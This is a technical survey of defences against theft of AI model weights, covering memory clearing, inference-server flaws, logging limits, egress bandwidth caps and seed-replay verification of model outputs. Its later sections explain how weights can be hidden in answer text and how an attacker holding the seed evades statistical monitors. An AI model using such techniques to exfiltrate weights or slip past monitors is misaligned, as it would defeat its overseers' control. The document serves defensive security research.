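A GPU's local memory has to be erased before an attacker's program can read it. One AMD driver erased it with a separate GPU program, but an attacker's program could run before the erasing program did. Programmers can instead add the erasing step to the end of each GPU program, but they have to check that the compiler keeps it, since a compiler may delete instructions that write zeros the program never reads.

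Finding every copy is harder still. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) looked for old prompts in the main memory of a server that runs models locally. After 12 users had taken turns, the researchers recovered text from 11 of them, in 110 copies. The server had copied each prompt while parsing the request and filling in a template, and the memory kept its contents after it was released. A patch that cleared selected structures reduced the number of copies to 78 and the volume of text by 69%, but the researchers could still recover text from 11 users. Clearing the model's stored intermediate results changed response times by less than 0.6%, so speed was not the obstacle.

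These were prompts rather than weights, which are easier to track because they sit in a few large blocks. A decryption key is more like a prompt, because it is short and passes through many functions that may each copy it.

### Flaws in inference servers

Other flaws let a remote attacker read a server's memory. In 2026, researchers disclosed two of them in Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machine. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an attacker can exploit the first with three requests and no password. The attacker uploads a model file whose header lists more numbers than the file contains. Ollama relies on the header while converting the model, so it reads past the end of the data into its own working memory and writes what it finds into the new model. The attacker then uses Ollama's ordinary upload feature to send that model to another server.

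The second flaw works in much the same way. No patch was available when CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) described it in April. The first flaw affects Ollama versions before 0.17.1, according to a public record quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026).

Neither advisory reports stolen weights. Cyera lists prompts, conversations and environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys). The CERT Coordination Center refers only to sensitive data. People mostly use Ollama to run openly published models, so thieves would have little reason to take the weights. But The Hacker News reports that the first flaw could expose the program's entire memory, including any weights stored there. A stolen access key could also open the storage where a weight file is kept.

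Testing can easily miss such errors. Ibrahim and colleagues ran more than 12 million tests in 24 hours on code that reads the same file format. None caused a crash, but the researchers warn that undiscovered flaws may remain. A proof of memory safety would show that the program never reads outside the block it is supposed to read, whatever the file's header contains. A weight server also doesn't need a feature that uploads models to addresses a client chooses.

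### Debuggers, profilers and detailed logs

A debugger can pause a program and display its memory, so anyone allowed to attach one to the inference program can read the weights. Many chips also have debug ports, which are hardware connections for testing that can give similar access without involving the operating system.

Profilers help engineers find slow code by counting events such as memory reads. If the toy server skips multiplications by zero, a profiler that counts multiplications shows exactly how many weights are zero, without the noise of a timing measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list both memory dumps and performance counters as ways around an accelerator's protections. They add that flaws in the accelerator could let someone switch debugging features back on.

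Detailed logs can reveal weights even if no weight ever appears in them. Take the tiny language model with a width of 2, whose last layer multiplies two internal numbers by a secret matrix. An engineer logs the internal numbers and the logits to investigate a strange answer. For the fourth token, the first two prompts give

$$a + 2b = 0, \qquad 3a + b = 5,$$

so the token's weights are $a = 2$ and $b = -1$. A client who sees only the logits can recover the matrix only up to an unknown factor, but the log removes that uncertainty. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, 4,096 independent records are enough in exact arithmetic. At two bytes per number, that is about 67 megabytes of log for a matrix of 34 megabytes. Rounding makes the result approximate.

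Telemetry, the data that software sends back to its manufacturer, makes the manufacturer an observer outside the company. For example, an accelerator's driver might include part of the accelerator's memory in a fault report. The owner should either block these reports or specify their contents as strictly as those of a reply to a client.

### Which remedies can be proved?

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for users of Apple devices, gives administrators no interactive access and restricts logs to a fixed list of fields. Apple designed the system to protect users' data, but both rules would also help protect weights. The table lists these rules and three other remedies, each with a property that a verifier could try to prove.

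| Remedy | Provable property | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No interactive access | No administrator's command returns anything that depends on the weights | No debug port bypasses the software |
| Fixed log fields | The log depends on the weights only through a specified function | The function reveals little |
| Attestation that debugging is off | The keyserver sends the key only after receiving a valid signed report that debugging is off | The report is true |
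| Encrypted dumps | Without the dump key, nobody can tell two models' dumps apart | The encryption is sound and the key stays secret |
| Clearing memory | Every cell of a region is zero before another program can read it | The hardware really erases the region |

The attestation rule is the simplest to prove because it is a trace property, but it depends on the chip's manufacturer. It also has to apply without exceptions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if a trusted environment can decrypt the weights in debug mode, someone can probably decrypt them outside the environment too.

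Encrypted dumps need the ideal-box definition for the same reason encrypted backups do. They also need a fixed length, because their size could otherwise depend on the weights.

A proof that memory is cleared should cover a whole region of memory instead of a list of objects. Ibrahim and colleagues' patch cleared a known set of objects and left the rest. If the proof shows that the server erases everything in a partition, there is no need to find each copy of the weights, as long as no copies leave the partition. The proof should also cover the compiled program, because the compiler might remove the erasing step.

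### Repairing a server without seeing its weights

These restrictions make engineers' work harder. Some faults appear only after days of heavy use, and a dump may be the only record of what went wrong. Logs also help to investigate break-ins, and Microsoft once lacked the logs it needed because it had not kept them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key system to decrypt weights, so a server without logs would be less secure in that respect.

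Engineers can reduce the conflict between debugging and confidentiality by reproducing the failure on a second server that runs the same software with random weights. If the fault recurs, they can use any debugger, because the dump contains none of the real weights. If it doesn't, the fault may depend on the real weights, which might, for example, make a number grow too large in one layer. Engineers then have to study the original dump inside the protected environment and take out only a short report.

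Automatic crash dumps should contain only items on an approved list, such as the error code and the names of the functions that were running. Saving everything and then removing known secrets fails whenever the software misses a copy of one.

Each log line is then a small declassification with its own release function. Suppose a crash record has four fields: one of 256 error codes, one of 128 layer numbers, one of 8 accelerator numbers, and memory use in 64 steps. It can carry at most

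$$8 + 7 + 3 + 6 = 24 \text{ bits}.$$

Even if malicious software chose every value in the records, sending a 1-terabyte weight file at 10,000 records a day would take about 91,000 years. This estimate doesn't count information carried by the timing of the records, so the server should write a fixed number of them at fixed times, adding blank records when there are too few real ones. A free-text field would invalidate the estimate, because a 1,000-character message can carry thousands of bits.

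The client must not be able to influence the list of fields. If a request could switch on detailed logging, or a prompt that crashes the server could trigger a full dump, the client would decide what the server releases, which violates robust declassification. A crash should produce the same short record no matter who caused it.

The decryption key needs a stricter rule than the weights do. Eleven of these records could carry the whole 256-bit key, so the log must satisfy plain noninterference with respect to the key. This rule doesn't hinder debugging, because engineers can diagnose a failed decryption from an error code without knowing the key's value.

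## Can a limit on outgoing data stop bulk theft of weights?

If an attacker takes over the inference software, theorems about what it sends no longer hold. But the attacker still has to get the weights out of the building, and sending a terabyte takes time.

Most secrets that thieves want, such as emails or source code, are small enough to send out in seconds. Model weights are enormous, while the text that customers receive is small. Ryan Greenblatt based a defence on this difference in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024). A company could put a device on its only outgoing cable that lets through a fixed number of bytes a day. If the customers' answers fit within that allowance and the weights don't, a thief needs more than a day to get the weights out, even if all the security behind the device has failed.

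### What there is to verify

The specification of such a cap requires only that the bytes sent in any 24 hours never exceed an allowance $A$. It doesn't mention weights, prompts or models. This is a trace property, so the prover doesn't have to compare two runs with different weights.

A standard scheme called a token bucket enforces the cap and still allows short bursts. (Its tokens are units of credit, not text.) The device holds a credit of bytes that grows at a steady rate $r$, up to a maximum $b$. Sending $n$ bytes uses up $n$ bytes of credit, and the device holds back whatever the credit doesn't cover. Start a clock at any moment, and let $S$ be the bytes sent and $L$ the credit left after $t$ days. Then

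$$S + L \le b + rt.$$

The inequality holds at the start, when $S$ is zero and $L$ is at most $b$. Waiting raises the left side no faster than the right, and sending moves bytes from $L$ to $S$ without changing their sum. Since $L$ is never negative, $S$ can't exceed $b + rt$. If $r$ is 80 gigabytes a day and $b$ is 20 gigabytes, at most 100 gigabytes can leave in any 24 hours.

In a discussion below *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026), Rinberg expects a limiter to need fewer than 200 lines of code. Proving that much code correct would take one person about eight months at the rate of the seL4 proofs. The cable itself could also set the limit, since a 10-megabit-per-second link can't carry more than 108 gigabytes a day.

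The trusted computing base leaves out the inference program, the driver and the accelerator, because nothing they do changes the count of outgoing bytes. It includes the building, because the proof fails if a second cable carries data out. Greenblatt suggests a data centre with one entrance, and several independent monitors that each get a copy of the signal from the outgoing fibre. The attacker must also be unable to change the limit over the network. Because the device counts only bytes, a compromised server could still send information through packet timing, unless the device sends packets of equal size at fixed intervals.

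### The arithmetic of waiting

Let $M$ be the size of the weights, $k$ the factor by which the attacker can compress them, and $s$ the share of the allowance that the attacker can use without detection. Then

$$\text{days to theft} = \frac{M}{k \times A \times s}.$$

For a model of 1 terabyte:

| Attacker's compression | Daily allowance | Whole allowance used | 1% of it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 terabyte | 1 day | 100 days |
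| None | 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| 16-fold | 100 gigabytes | 15 hours | 62 days |
| 100-fold | 100 gigabytes | 2.4 hours | 10 days |

The cap guarantees only the third column. To rely on the fourth, the owner needs a way to detect a thief who uses more than 1%.

### How much text leaves, and how large is the model?

Outsiders have to estimate both figures. Rinberg puts OpenAI's output at 1 terabyte of text a day and the size of a frontier model at about 1 terabyte. He bases the output figure on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He allows 2 bytes per token, assumes that half the tokens are output, and guesses that OpenAI produces four times OpenRouter's output. Those assumptions give 4 terabytes, because a trillion two-byte tokens take up 2 terabytes, not the 500 gigabytes he uses.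 If only a tenth of the tokens are output, as a reader of his post suggests, the result is 0.8 terabytes, so 1 terabyte is still a fair but rough guess.

The same reader estimates that each data centre outputs 1 to 10 terabytes per day and that the weights take up 1 to 10 terabytes, based mainly on Google's published token counts and Elon Musk's statements about the size of the Grok models. Rinberg largely agrees. With those ranges, the time in the first row of the table could be anywhere from 2.4 hours to 10 days.

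Greenblatt had even hoped that everything a model ever wrote might take up less space than its weights. He reasoned that a company expecting to generate far more text than it trained on would do better to spend more on training. His example was a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth. If the text compresses to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes.

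The 2026 estimates are much less favourable. At 1 terabyte a day, a company sends out as much data each day as its model's weights contain. Even compressed tenfold, six months of answers total 18 times the size of the weights. For a busy public service, a cap can delay theft but can't rule it out. Greenblatt gave his own proposal only a 25% chance of cheaply preventing every theft that doesn't involve physical entry, and a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence.

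### Compressing the answers

The owner can set a lower allowance by compressing the answers before they reach the device. In Greenblatt's design, the strong model writes the answer inside the boundary, and a weak model that the owner could tolerate losing runs on both sides. Arithmetic coding encodes each token in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the weak model gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.665 takes 0.59 bits, and one with 0.090 takes 3.47. A computer outside uses its copy of the weak model to recover the text exactly. Prompts use none of the allowance because they only travel inwards.

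*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of coding on real chatbot conversations. An open model with 7 billion parameters compressed the text to 18% of the space that plain token numbers would take. The researchers then trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model in one topic, which cut the figure to 9%. When software chose the adapter from the prompt alone, it picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but the text still compressed to 10%. Results ranged from 5% for role-play to 11% for general chat.

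At 9%, an output of 1 terabyte a day needs a daily allowance of 90 gigabytes, so stealing the uncompressed weights would take 11 days. But both sides have to compute exactly the same probabilities. If the outer computer rounds one addition differently, it can decode a wrong token and then garble everything after it. The researchers propose restarting the code at intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but they still consider the problem open.

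Customers don't usually need the exact wording of an answer, so the owner can shrink answers further by rewording them. Asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible reduced answers to competition mathematics problems to between 3% and 4% of their original size.

The most extreme method sends ten bits instead of text. A small model drafts an answer, asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about the draft, and revises it using the replies. The inner data centre can work out the questions by running the small model itself, so only the one-bit replies leave. Rinberg and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the strong one. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had got wrong, the ten replies let Haiku solve 23 to 72% on the easier tests and 7 to 38% on the harder ones.

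Most of this improvement seems to come from giving Haiku a second try. On a test of school mathematics, Haiku recovered 19% of the problems when it answered its own questions and 23% when Opus answered them. On competition problems, it recovered 11% alone and 7% with Opus. The 72% comes from only 12 problems, and Opus could see the correct answers while replying. In the failures, Haiku often checked each step of an approach that was wrong from the start. On programming tasks, it asked about minor style issues while its program still contained the bug.

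Rinberg calculates that if the method worked every time, a theft that now takes one day would take 250, but he says it isn't ready for use. For now, the evidence supports about a tenfold cut for ordinary answers.

### Compressing the weights

A thief can also compress the weights, and has more freedom than an engineer who needs the compressed model to run quickly. The thief can send a badly damaged copy and repair it afterwards by training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this on two small open models in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Their method divides the weights into groups, replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short list of patterns, and then compresses the remaining errors in the same way.

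The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing earns about 25.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | Original score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 |
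| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The paper claims compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The second row is its evidence for 16-fold compression, although 1.15 bits per weight is closer to 14-fold. The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold. It got only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller one, so a thief who trained it for longer could probably do better.

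The evidence for compression of 100-fold or more is weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.1 bits per weight and found that the weights had changed little on average, but they didn't test whether the model could still answer questions. They suspect that larger models are easier to compress. If so, frontier models may be more exposed to theft than these small ones, but nobody has shown this with a working model.

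These reductions are relative to 16 bits per weight, but companies often store models at 8 or 4. If the 1-terabyte file already uses 8 bits per weight, compressing it to 1.15 bits shrinks it only sevenfold, and the theft takes about a day and a half instead of 15 hours. An owner should still plan for 15 hours, since the thief's methods will improve.

The owner can try to make compression harder. Brown and colleagues retrained a model so that its weights were less alike, but this made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. They also examined a scheme that keeps changing the weights without changing what the model computes. For example, an attention layer depends on two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so the server can multiply one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse transpose. Pieces the thief collected on different days would no longer fit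 together. But a thief can convert a layer's pieces to a standard form. In the researchers' test, this was enough to rebuild a usable layer, though reassembling a whole model proved much harder. A thief who can store one complete copy on a compromised machine avoids the problem.

The most practical of their measures helps only after a theft. The owner hides a 128-bit mark in the weights to record which data centre held them and when. The mark survived further training, but the researchers didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

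### What share can a thief use?

A thief who doesn't mind being noticed can use the whole allowance by making every server send weights instead of answering customers. A reader of Rinberg's post pointed out that somebody would surely notice if every request failed for a day. But with 16-fold compression, the owner has 15 hours to notice, find the cause and cut the connection. Rinberg treats the cap as a way to make a theft take days, rather than finish before anyone can react.

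A thief can steal weights less noticeably by using only the gap between the cap and actual demand. If the cap is 100 gigabytes a day and customers use 70, the other 30 can carry weights without slowing anyone's answers. Stealing one terabyte then takes 33 days, or 2 days with 16-fold compression. A token bucket narrows this gap because stored credit can cover short peaks, so the owner doesn't have to set the daily cap as if every minute were the busiest.

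The thief can also hide data in the wording of answers to accomplices. Brown and colleagues assume that a tenth of the text's bits can carry hidden data and that the thief runs 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily accounts, which makes $s$ 1 in 5,000. Sending an uncompressed model of 3.6 terabytes would then take about 16 years. If the owner has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief has a 0.2% chance of finishing. With 32-fold compression, the theft takes 188 days and has an 83% chance of success. The researchers acknowledge that these figures ignore how much easier heavier traffic is to spot. The assumed 200,000 accounts is also about eight times as many as in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February.

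Compressing the honest answers makes hiding data harder. At 9%, an honest answer needs about 2 bits per word. The best published method of hiding data in text hides up to 5 bits per word, and an answer carrying that much can't be compressed below 5 bits per word. Dishonest answers would therefore use up the allowance more than twice as fast as honest ones. To catch a thief who hides less data in each answer, a defender would have to check the answers' content.

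### Caps in practice

Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as part of the AI Safety Level 3 safeguards defined in its own policy. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that weights are leaving. The announcement doesn't specify the limit, but Anthropic said it expects to lower it until stealing the weights without being detected first would be very difficult, even from heavily compromised systems.

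To install the controls, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it says improved its ability to detect attacks. Anthropic's longer report on the safeguards describes the controls as experimental and as a step towards networks with no outside connection. The safeguards as a whole are not designed to stop state attackers or insiders with access to systems that handle weights.

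The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter. It requires hardware that limits the outgoing data from each "Weight Enclave", the isolated part of the network where models run. The limit relies on the stated assumption that the models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where this assumption fails, the draft calls for other controls.

The SL5 draft mostly avoids the problem by having no public customers. The whole SL5 network is cut off from outside networks, and its main intended user is a company whose models do AI research internally. Such a company can also send less data out by removing the models' reasoning before results leave the enclave. The draft doesn't set a numerical limit, so each organisation chooses one based on its models' size and the threats it expects.

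According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group developing the standard works with over 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and chip providers. Their involvement doesn't commit any company to adopting the standard.

### Pictures, many sites and small files

A limit on outgoing data works better for text than for images because text takes up much less space. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, so a single 1.5-megabyte image equals 50 days of text. Under their assumptions about accounts and hidden data, stealing the 3.6-terabyte model would take the following times.

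| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A company can avoid most of this increase by putting the image and speech software outside the boundary. The language model then sends out only a description of the picture or the words to speak. This doesn't work if the valuable model generates the pictures itself.

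A cap on each machine is also much weaker than it looks. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), which studies such limits as a way for a company to prove that it isn't training a new model, estimates that a group of 72 accelerators running a large model needs to send about 1.4 megabytes a second. At that rate, one group would take over eight days to leak a terabyte. A thousand groups, each sending a different part, would take 12 minutes, so the limit must apply to the total sent by all groups.

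Separate limits for each data centre also add up. If ten sites hold the model and each may send 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker who controls all ten needs one day to copy the weights instead of ten. All the sites probably run the same inference software, so one tampered update could compromise them together. The owner can divide a single allowance among the sites, or keep the most valuable model at only a few of them.

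Researchers inside the company may need more bandwidth than customers do. Suppose a researcher wants to study the internal numbers of a model that produces 4,096 of them per token at each layer. At two bytes each, the numbers from one layer for a million tokens fill 8 gigabytes, and those from 50 layers fill about 410 gigabytes, or four days' allowance. Greenblatt would put these researchers' computers in a second zone next to the data centre, with its own cap on data leaving for the outside world. The SL5 draft moves such work into the enclave. It also requires companies to transport anything too large for the cap, including whole models, on encrypted drives, and acknowledges that this may make training a model across several sites infeasible.

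A cap on outgoing data cannot protect a small file if it lets a useful service run. Rinberg's example is a team that runs an openly published model with a private adapter of 100 megabytes. If the team sends out 1 gigabyte a day, an attacker could extract the adapter in 2.4 hours. At 100 gigabytes a day, it would take 86 seconds. An attacker could also use the company's own accelerators to distil the model into a smaller one. A 16-gigabyte model could be sent out in less than four hours at the higher rate, although Greenblatt thinks that so much unauthorised computing would be hard to hide. The cap does not affect distillation by customers, because it is meant to let their answers through.

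Finally, a terabyte fits on a drive that a person can carry. Greenblatt proposes searching everyone who leaves the data centre and having staff work in groups of five who watch one another. The SL5 draft requires at least two cleared people for work in areas where staff may handle the weights. But the draft also allows encrypted drives containing whole models to leave the building. Anyone who steals such a drive needs only its key, which is small enough to pass through the cap.

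## Can replaying a model's answers expose hidden weight data?

A cap on outgoing data limits how many bytes leave, but not what they contain. An inside attacker can still send weight data to an accomplice through the wording of ordinary answers, because most sentences have several reasonable continuations and the choice among them can encode data.

The entropy of the text limits how much data can hide this way. For the three-token model with logits 2, 1 and 0, the entropy at temperature 1 is

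$$0.665 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.665} + 0.245 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.245} + 0.090 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.090} \approx 1.20 \text{ bits}.$$

If the attacker has to keep the tokens in their usual proportions, each token can carry at most 1.20 bits on average. A 500-token answer could then hide up to 600 bits, more than twice the length of a 256-bit decryption key.

### Why a filter on the text misses it

The simplest filter looks for suspicious patterns, such as long rows of digits. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed a better one that uses a small language model to measure each message's perplexity, or how surprising the text is. Such a filter could still be useful despite many false alarms. Even if the owner let 100 megabytes of flagged text through every day, stealing 2 terabytes would take 20,000 days.

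A perplexity filter catches someone who writes out weights as text, but it can miss weights hidden in tokens that the model finds plausible, because those tokens have low perplexity. A cleverer filter would not solve the problem. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn. It shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, text can carry almost as much hidden information as its entropy allows, while an efficient filter flags it hardly more often than honest text. The scheme in the proof is inefficient, but the theorem suggests that the defender should reduce the entropy instead of improving the filter.

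### Replaying an answer with its seed

Once the seed is fixed, the sampler's choice of tokens is almost fully determined. Rinberg and colleagues therefore propose a verification server, a separate machine that uses a trusted copy of the model to recompute a random selection of answers from their logged prompts and seeds.

Their experiments use a sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick. The seed gives each token a random offset, and the server adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose one seed turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 into totals of 2.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The first token leads by 1.5, and no plausible rounding difference could change that. Another seed might produce totals of 2.10, 2.05 and 0.3. Rounding could reverse a lead of 0.05, so the verifier has to accept either of the first two tokens, but it can still reject the third.

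The verifier runs the model once over the prompt and the server's full answer, which gives the logits at every position, and then applies the seed at each position. If it regenerated the answer instead, a single difference, even from an honest server, would change all the text after it. Processing existing text in one pass also typically handles 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as generating new text.

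Honest runs differ more often on some systems than on others. In their fixed-seed test of OpenAI's API, Rinberg and colleagues merged 1,000 answers to one prompt into a tree, and about 95% of its points had only one continuation. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) treats the comparison as a hypothesis test, in which the verifier checks whether numerical noise alone could explain the differences. The same test can reveal a wrong model or wrong sampling settings, so a provider could also use it to find bugs.

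### A bound on the leak

Rinberg and colleagues define security through a game. A referee draws a seed and $n$ random bits, which stand for the weights. The compromised server sees both and writes an answer. If the check flags the answer, the attacker loses. Otherwise the accomplice reads the answer, and the attacker wins if the accomplice names all $n$ bits correctly. A check is $(\alpha, \varepsilon)$-secure if it flags honest answers with probability at most $\alpha$ and no attacker wins with probability greater than $2^{-n} + \varepsilon$, where $2^{-n}$ is the chance that a blind guess is right.

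Suppose the check accepts at most $N$ different answers for a given prompt and seed. The accomplice can then name at most $N$ different bit strings, even if it knows the seed, so

$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins}] \le \frac{N}{2^n}.$$

The counting bound on transcripts applies here too, but far fewer transcripts pass the check. If $A_t$ is the set of tokens that the check accepts at position $t$, an answer can carry at most $\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$ bits without raising an alarm. For a 500-token answer in which 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the limit is 10 bits. Without the check, the limit for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would be about 8,300 bits.

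The theorem's bound on false alarms is much less useful. With that vocabulary, the bound falls below 1 only if the check tolerates more than 16.6 bits per token, and a check that loose restricts nothing. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured in experiments.

An attacker could also search for answers with unusually many near ties. Another theorem rules this out if the accomplice doesn't know the seed, the random numbers for each token depend on the tokens before it, and the server has little time to search. For the same 2% of positions, the limit is then just above 0.02 bits per token. A third theorem covers a design in which a trusted machine supplies the random numbers one token at a time. Its limit is meant to be stricter, but the printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token for the same values, so it needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

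### What the check has to trust

These bounds assume that the verification server has not been compromised. It holds a second copy of the weights, but it only needs to send verdicts, so the owner can limit its outgoing data to a tiny amount. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having separate teams run several verifiers, or using a version of the code from before the break-in.

The log must also record exactly what the server sent. A compromised server that kept its own log could record the model's real answer and send a different one. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, Petrie and Mühlhäuser (2026) pass all traffic through a separate device that records cryptographic commitments to it. They designed this setup for parties who have agreed on limits to AI computing but don't trust each other's hardware, and a server holding confidential weights could use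 it too.

The attacker must not know which answers the verifier will check, or they could hide data only in the others. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, however large the total traffic is.

Finally, the bounds assume that the server's software doesn't choose the seeds and that there are no side channels.

### What the experiments found

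Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Their classifier labels a token safe if noise could plausibly explain it. Other tokens are labeled suspicious if they rank near the top of the model's raw logits, and dangerous if they don't. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker limited to tokens that pass the check can use at most 0.5% of the channel's full capacity. For a 1-terabyte model and 1 terabyte of outgoing text a day, this increases the time needed to steal the weights from about 1 day to over 200 days.

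The paper gives the false-positive rate as $10^{-2}$ in one place and $10^{-2}$ percent in another. The percentage must be the intended figure, because the charts plot the rate in percent and the authors elsewhere put it at about 0.01%. This rate is per token, so about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a false alarm.

The 200-fold slowdown is relative to an attacker who uses every bit of every token. That attacker's output would be gibberish, which a perplexity filter would catch. Chatbot answers compress to about 9% of the size of their token numbers, or roughly 1.5 bits per token, so an attacker who keeps the text plausible can already send only about that much. The check reduces this to 0.08 bits per token, a factor of nearly 20. The slowdown also depends on the prompts, which an accomplice can choose. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference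 Verification*, measured slowdowns of 146 to 254 times on ordinary prompts across six models, but only 60 to 118 times when the attacker chose the prompts.

### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker may leave too little evidence in any one answer, so the owner needs a rule for combining evidence across answers. Rinberg and colleagues left that rule to whoever deploys the check. In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr supplied one in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*.

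Between 41 and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so counting the answers that contain one doesn't work. The margin between the two leading totals is more informative. Among honest tokens, 10 to 40% mismatched where this margin was smallest, but fewer than 0.1% did where it was largest. The monitor therefore checks each answer for a mismatch with a margin above a set threshold.

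Let $q$ be an upper bound on how often honest answers do, estimated from trusted traffic. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

$$1 + \lambda(A - q),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor sets the stake $\lambda$ from earlier answers, up to a maximum of $0.5/q$. If $q$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 5, a wide mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If honest answers contain a wide mismatch 10% of the time, the average factor is $0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the score has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. The actual monitor averages seven such scores with different margins. Allowing for bad luck in estimating $q$, its total false-alarm probability is at most 1%.

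The researchers tested it on 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each model and attack, drawn from a pool of 250 recorded answers.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Median answers before alarm, attacker lacks seed | Streams caught, attacker has seed (highest rate tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 100% at 0.036 bits per token |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 100% at 0.047 bits per token |
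| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% at 0.030 bits per token |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 1.7% at 0.046 bits per token |

The monitor caught every stream from an attacker without the seed and raised no alarm on honest streams. An attacker who knows the seed can limit their changes to near ties, where honest mismatches are common. At the lowest leak rates tested, 0.007 to 0.010 bits per token, the monitor missed nearly all of this attacker's leaks on every model.

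Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried flagging a stream at its first dangerous token. This rule flagged 98 to 100% of honest streams and never caught the attacker who lacked the seed. So many false alarms are expected with a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token, because each stream contains tens of thousands of tokens. The result is evidence against using the classifier this way, which Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended, but it does not affect their bound on capacity.

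More calibration data would probably help. With only 125 answers to estimate $q$, the bound can't fall below 5.6%, even for a kind of mismatch that never occurred, but a provider could use millions. But the test servers handled one request at a time, and the most common source of honest mismatches is changes in how a busy server groups its requests. A commercial service might therefore have more honest mismatches for an attacker to hide among. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same and that the server was clean during calibration.

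### Fingerprints and proofs

Other methods, such as activation fingerprints, check a server's computation without relying on sampled tokens. The fingerprints are short summaries of the model's internal numbers, which a verifier compares with those from its own run. A match shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a dishonest server could write any text and then run the model over it to produce matching fingerprints.

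*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof in which the server commits to all its intermediate values and then reveals a few along random paths through the network. This takes milliseconds and detects a server that uses a substantially different model. It doesn't address hidden weight data, because a thief can run the right model and change only the choice of tokens. Checking only part of the computation can also still be slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports 13.9 hours for one inference on Llama-2-70B, nearly all of it spent running the model in whole-number arithmetic before the proof began.

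In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues considered full proofs impractical because they took hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter model's computation over a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof covers every token, including the seeded sampling, so the model and seed allow exactly one answer and nothing can be hidden in the choice of tokens.

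| Method | What a pass establishes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with the seed | The tokens are close to what the model and seed prescribe | Usually less than writing the answer |
| Activation fingerprint | The model processed this text | A similar pass over the text |
| Sampled proof (Anchuri and colleagues) | The server did not use a very different model | Milliseconds to prove |
| Full proof (Solberg) | The tokens are exactly what the model and seed prescribe | 41 to 50 times the inference |

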